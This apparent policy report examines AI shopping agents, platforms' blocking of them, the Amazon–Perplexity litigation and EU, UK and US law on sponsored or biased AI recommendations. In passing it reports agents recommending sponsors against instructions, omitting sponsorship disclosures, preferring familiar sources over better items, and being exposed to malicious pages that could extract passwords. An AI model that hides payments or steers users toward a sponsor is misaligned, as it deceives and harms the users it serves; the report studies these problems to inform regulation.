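A user-side agent is of little use if platforms can keep it out. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that platforms will find this increasingly difficult. Connecting two services used to require engineers to write and maintain custom software, and a large platform had little reason to help its rivals connect to it. An LLM agent can translate between data formats by itself, and if a platform offers no API, the agent can click through the pages made for people.

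Marro and Torr conclude that agents make such connections cheap and "effectively unavoidable". They point to WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites. The best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%.

The evidence supports the word "cheap" better than the word "unavoidable". WebArena's websites are built for testing and have no defences against agents, whereas Amazon and eBay have both blocked agents that could use their pages. Marro and Torr acknowledge that platforms are adding defences and that many terms of service forbid automated access.

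### Choosing a seller on Amazon

Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, and an algorithm called the BuyBox picks the default seller. Khan and colleagues gave language models real sets of competing offers and compared the models' choices with the BuyBox's. Shoppers rarely know these sellers by name, so the models had to rely on details such as price, delivery time, ratings and number of reviews.

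The BuyBox strongly favoured offers that Amazon sold or shipped itself. The models gave more weight to price and ratings, even when not told what to prioritise. Dash and colleagues, who collected the data, had earlier found that human shoppers differed from the BuyBox in a similar way, so in this respect the models chose more like customers than Amazon's algorithm did.

The models also responded to instructions to focus on price or delivery, but they weighted product features differently. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more weight to price than the others did, and Mistral Nemo gave more weight to ratings. The choice of model therefore affects which features are prioritised, probably without the user knowing it.

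Khan and colleagues see potential for agents that counter algorithms like the BuyBox. Their result is encouraging, but they compared a commercial algorithm with models that had no commercial instructions. If Amazon told the same models to favour its own offers, they might choose much as the BuyBox does. The benefit to users therefore seems to depend on who instructs the model, not on using a language model. Amazon could also argue that its own deliveries are more reliable, which a comparison of prices and ratings might miss.

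### Problems a user-side agent would still have

A model keeps the preferences it learned in training when it works for the user. The agents that Song and colleagues tested on the live web did not serve a sponsor or platform, but they still often chose a worse item from a source they preferred over a better one from a source they avoided.

A user-side agent may be harder to secure, because it reads pages from the whole web and may hold the user's passwords and card details. A malicious page could trick it into revealing them. Marro and Torr also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that people who only monitor a machine become worse at stepping in. Someone who no longer does the shopping may not notice a wrong order until it arrives.

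Someone also has to pay for the agent, and an agent funded by commission has much the same conflict of interest as a booking site. Suppose, using invented figures, that a user pays €60 a year for a subscription and books three stays at €300 each. A 10% commission on those stays would bring in €90, so the agent's maker would earn more from the hotels than from the user.

Meta's Muse, an assistant that shops on other companies' websites, works across platforms like a user-side agent, but Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Kapoor and colleagues would judge Muse by whose interests it serves, and its ability to work outside Meta's own apps doesn't settle whether it serves the user or Meta.

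### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

American courts are now deciding whether a platform can refuse such agents. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop this, complaining that the company had "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). The assistant did not send a signal identifying it as an AI agent, which would have allowed Amazon to block it.

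Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district judge called it a close case but ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit court of appeals suspended that order and then cancelled it on 4 August 2026.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) held that the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is the user's tool. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable.

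Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, and so might damage customers' goodwill towards Amazon. The court found this evidence weak, because customers had chosen to use the assistant and might not blame Amazon. The court was also unconvinced by the evidence on security, since only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

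The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds or different facts. Amazon can still set its own terms of service. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, in which it also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had started to block Muse the evening before. Muse's users saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Relying on these conditions puts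 shoppers at risk, because a customer who breaks a shop's terms could lose their account even if the agent's maker has broken no law.

### Do platforms have good reasons to block agents?

*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for the block. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment details but cannot see them. Amazon also compared Muse to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

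Requiring agents to identify themselves seems reasonable, since a shop has to distinguish customers' agents from fraudsters. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and Amazon has a commercial reason to block outside agents. It sells its own shopping assistant and complains that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. A rule that served users would need to require agents to identify themselves and also limit when platforms can refuse them.

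Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too (TechSpot, 2026, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*), and other companies may follow. eBay has started to block some outside agents, including Muse, and its user agreement forbids agents that place orders without human review (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*). One user had relied on Muse for a daily list of watches for sale, which involved no purchases. When journalists tested the block in November, Muse sometimes sent people to other websites that copied eBay's listings, so a block can push users towards less reliable sources.

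The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announces binding measures that give competing AI services the same access to Android features as Google's Gemini. The measures do not require online shops to let agents use their websites.

### Which laws cover an AI-written answer?

Several major laws are broad enough to cover agents that select and summarise items, though none was written specifically for them. The table lists the main ones and how they were used up to December 2026.

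| Law | Does it cover an AI-written answer? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act: explaining recommendations | Probably, when a shop's or booking site's agent selects or orders items | Binding promises from the shopping site AliExpress in 2025, not about AI answers |
| EU Digital Services Act: systemic risk | Yes, on the largest platforms and search engines | A demand for information about Bing's AI features in 2024 |
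| EU AI Act: ban on manipulation | Yes, if it is likely to cause significant harm | No known case against a search or shopping agent |
| EU consumer law: hidden paid rankings | Yes, in answers to product searches | No known case about an AI answer |
| EU Digital Markets Act: self-preferencing | Yes in principle, for designated services | A €460 million fine for Google, not about AI Overviews |
| EU competition law | Under investigation | A case on AI Overviews, open since December 2025 |
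| UK digital markets law | Yes, for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google designated in October 2025; rules for publishers proposed in January 2026 |
| US consumer protection law | Yes, if the answer deceives buyers | Action against a comparison site with paid rankings in 2020 |

### Recommendations, risks and manipulation in the EU

The Digital Services Act defines a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises information on a platform, including in response to a user's search. An agent that narrows ten hotels to three summary cards seems to fit this definition. A platform that uses a recommender system must explain the system's main criteria in its terms and conditions, and the largest services must also offer an option that isn't based on profiling the user.

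A booking site could comply with the duty to explain by listing price, location, reviews and commission. But if its model has learned to prefer a familiar hotel chain, nobody wrote that preference down, and the operator may not know about it. The published explanation could then be honest and still omit what decided the traveller's result. The duty applies to platforms that host other people's content, so it fits a booking site better than a search engine.

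Once the Commission designates them, search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public health, media pluralism and consumers. In May 2024 the Commission formally demanded information from Microsoft about such risks from Bing's AI features, so it evidently considers AI answers in a designated search engine to be covered. However, the law sets no standard for how accurate a summary must be.

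The AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It probably wouldn't cover the sponsored-book experiment, because a wrongly chosen $7 book does little harm. The payday loan experiment is closer to a violation, because the Act separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their economic situation, if significant harm is likely. That ban could cover an agent that promotes very expensive loans to someone in serious financial trouble. However, according to the Act's introduction, ordinary, lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself, so a regulator would have to show that the agent did more than promote a product.

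Older consumer law is more useful for everyday cases. Under EU rules on unfair commercial practices, a company that answers a product search must clearly disclose any payment for a higher ranking. They define ranking as the prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them, so if a hotel pays to be the assistant's top recommendation, the site must disclose the payment. The rules don't cover an assistant's preference for certain sources if nobody paid for it.

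### Favouring the operator's own services

The EU's Digital Markets Act bars designated companies from ranking their own services above competitors' similar services. Its definition of ranking applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated", so an agent that recommends a single hotel is still ranking.

In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule and €430 million over its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The decision behind the first fine, *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026), found that Google Search had favoured Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that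 the finding did not cover AI Overviews.

Rijo explains that the Commission's test is met when Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, competitors offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google treats its own more favourably. A set of results counts as a distinct service if, for example, users can filter and compare offers in order to buy, or if the results come from a chosen pool of suppliers instead of the whole web.

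By this test, an AI Overview that summarises ordinary web pages is probably part of the search engine. An AI answer with bookable hotels, prices and filters looks more like a separate hotel service. Rijo points out that the argument about chosen suppliers could apply to anything built mainly on licensed data. It could therefore apply to an AI answer that relies on such data, even if the answer sells nothing.

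The rule would do less for a hotel that loses out because a competitor pays more commission. That competitor isn't the booking site's own service, so the main ban doesn't apply. The hotel would have to rely on a vaguer requirement that ranking conditions be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

### Investigations of AI Overviews

Publishers object that Google uses their work to write answers that replace visits to their websites. The European Commission opened a competition investigation into this in December 2025, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Commission was asking publishers whether they would use Google's new opt-out and what commercial factors would influence their decision.

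Five French publishing and marketing groups added a complaint on 29 October 2026, three months after AI Overviews arrived in France. They say that publishers depend on Google for readers but have no effective control over how its AI features use their content. The groups have not published the complaint, and their statement gives no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge their evidence (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

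A French press association has also asked the country's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*.

Britain chose to set rules in advance. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the authority to impose specific requirements on the company. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search, and requiring Google to credit sources properly in AI answers.

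Under the British approach, the authority can act before anyone proves an offence, but it has to predict which rules will help. The EU is investigating what Google has already done, and publishers may lose readers for years before the investigation ends.

### Advertising law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. Its staff told search engines in 2002 and again in 2013 to distinguish paid results clearly from others. The 2013 letters also covered results that a voice assistant reads aloud, so applying the same principle to written AI answers should not pose much legal difficulty.

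The closest precedent is the FTC's case over paid rankings on the comparison site LendEDU, which agreed to pay $350,000 in 2020. A booking assistant that secretly recommended hotels in return for payment would be doing much the same. The models in Wu and colleagues' tests often failed to disclose sponsorship. A company that released such an agent would be taking a legal risk, even if it had not told the model to leave out the disclosure.

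Deception law is much weaker against bias that nobody pays for. If an agent prefers Walmart because of its training, the operator has hidden no payment, and the FTC would probably have to show that the operator made a false claim, such as a promise of neutral advice. Operators can also argue that choosing results is free speech. A US federal court accepted this argument for the Chinese search engine Baidu in 2014, although the US Constitution does not protect misleading advertising.

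### Labels for sponsored items

Existing law relies heavily on labels, but in the book experiment a warning and labels had no clear effect on how many people chose sponsored books. Labels still let regulators and journalists count paid recommendations, and they help users who want to avoid them. More detailed disclosure of a chatbot's instructions worked better in the British political study, though nobody has tested it in a shop.

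Operators can argue that long disclosures annoy people and that a clear label satisfies the law. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's adverts are labelled and separate from its answers. Separation probably protects users better, since a label can't correct an answer that already argues for the sponsor. A regulator could require that the system writing the answer receives no information about who has paid. Such a rule would be hard to check from outside, and it would not suit a shop whose main business is to promote its own stock.

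### Control over sources

Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust or override an agent's source preferences. Their results suggest that a specific instruction, such as one to focus on price, works better than a general one to be unbiased. Using ordinary software to remove a website's listings before the model sees them would be more reliable still, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The traveller could use such a setting to block a booking site they never want to see.

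It is harder to make the agent treat the remaining sites fairly. Users can't correct a preference they don't know the agent has, and hiding the sites' names from the model only partly removes that preference.

The risk that users will choose poor settings is a reason to offer good defaults, but a weak reason to prevent people from changing them. An operator might object that some users would choose unreliable news outlets, or exclude useful sources and then blame the agent for poor answers. Amazon's complaint that outside agents ignore customers' shopping history reflects a similar view, that the platform knows what its customers want.

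### Opt-outs for publishers

An opt-out gives a publisher control over its text but probably won't bring back many readers. If one newspaper opts out, Google can still write the overview from other pages, and the overview will still reduce clicks on the results below it. The newspaper also loses the few visits it got from links inside overviews.

If many publishers opt out together, Google may lack good pages for its summaries. An opt-out is therefore most useful for bargaining for payment, and large publishers or groups can use it better than a small website can. However, competition law may limit how far rival publishers can coordinate.

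Google maintains that total clicks from search are stable. It could also argue that users lose if good sources withdraw, which is a legitimate concern because agents already send readers to state-run media when established news sites block AI companies' crawlers. Payment would give publishers a reason to stay, but someone would have to set a price, and a publisher's value to an overview is hard to measure when the model combines several pages.

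### Access for researchers

The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. This includes some data about ChatGPT. The Commission has enforced such duties. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

Access does less for users directly than the other remedies here, but those remedies depend on it. A regulator needs data on commissions and a way to run tests to tell whether an agent follows a rule on sponsors. The EU's right of access covers systemic risks on the largest services, so it might not help a researcher who wants to know whether a medium-sized booking site favours certain hotels.

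Operators object that access threatens users' privacy and operators' trade secrets, and could help people manipulate the ranking. If a request would expose confidential information or create a security risk, the Act allows an operator to ask for changes to it.

### A duty of loyalty

A lawyer or trustee may not put their own profit before a client's interests. A duty of loyalty would apply the same principle to companies that run agents. Neither the EU nor the United States imposes a general duty of this kind on them. The Data Care Act, which US senators first introduced in 2018, would create a duty of loyalty for companies that handle personal data, but Congress has not passed it.

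For a recommendation, the duty could take a form that an auditor can test. The agent's choice should stay the same when only the operator's profit changes:

choice (request, offers, commission A) = choice (request, offers, commission B)

If the assistant recommends the guesthouse when all hotels pay 15% commission, it should still do so when the hotel next door pays 25%. A weaker rule would let commission decide between equally good hotels, which leaves the traveller no worse off. The operator would have to show that the hotels were equally good.

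The experiments with sponsored flights suggest that the duty should apply to the agent's behaviour rather than its instructions. GPT-5.1 usually recommended the sponsor even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always left out the payday lenders, which shows that better behaviour is possible. A duty that covered only the system prompt would treat the two models alike.

Operators can fairly object that a shop does not owe its customers what a lawyer owes clients. Nobody expects a Walmart employee to recommend a cheaper rug at Target, and customers know that a shop wants to sell. A strict duty might also remove the income that pays for free assistants, and operators could face lawsuits over every disappointing hotel. The equation above addresses only the concern about lawsuits, because a recommendation can be disappointing without depending on commission.

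The objection is strongest for an assistant that plainly belongs to one shop. It is weaker for an agent presented as finding the best option for the user, and weakest for one that makes purchases, because the user may never see the alternatives. A law could therefore require loyalty only from agents that offer independent advice or spend the user's money, and require shop assistants to disclose that they are selling. Muse and Perplexity's assistant would probably fall under the stricter rule. Amazon's assistant would be a harder case, because it advises customers on what to buy but belongs to the company that sells the products.
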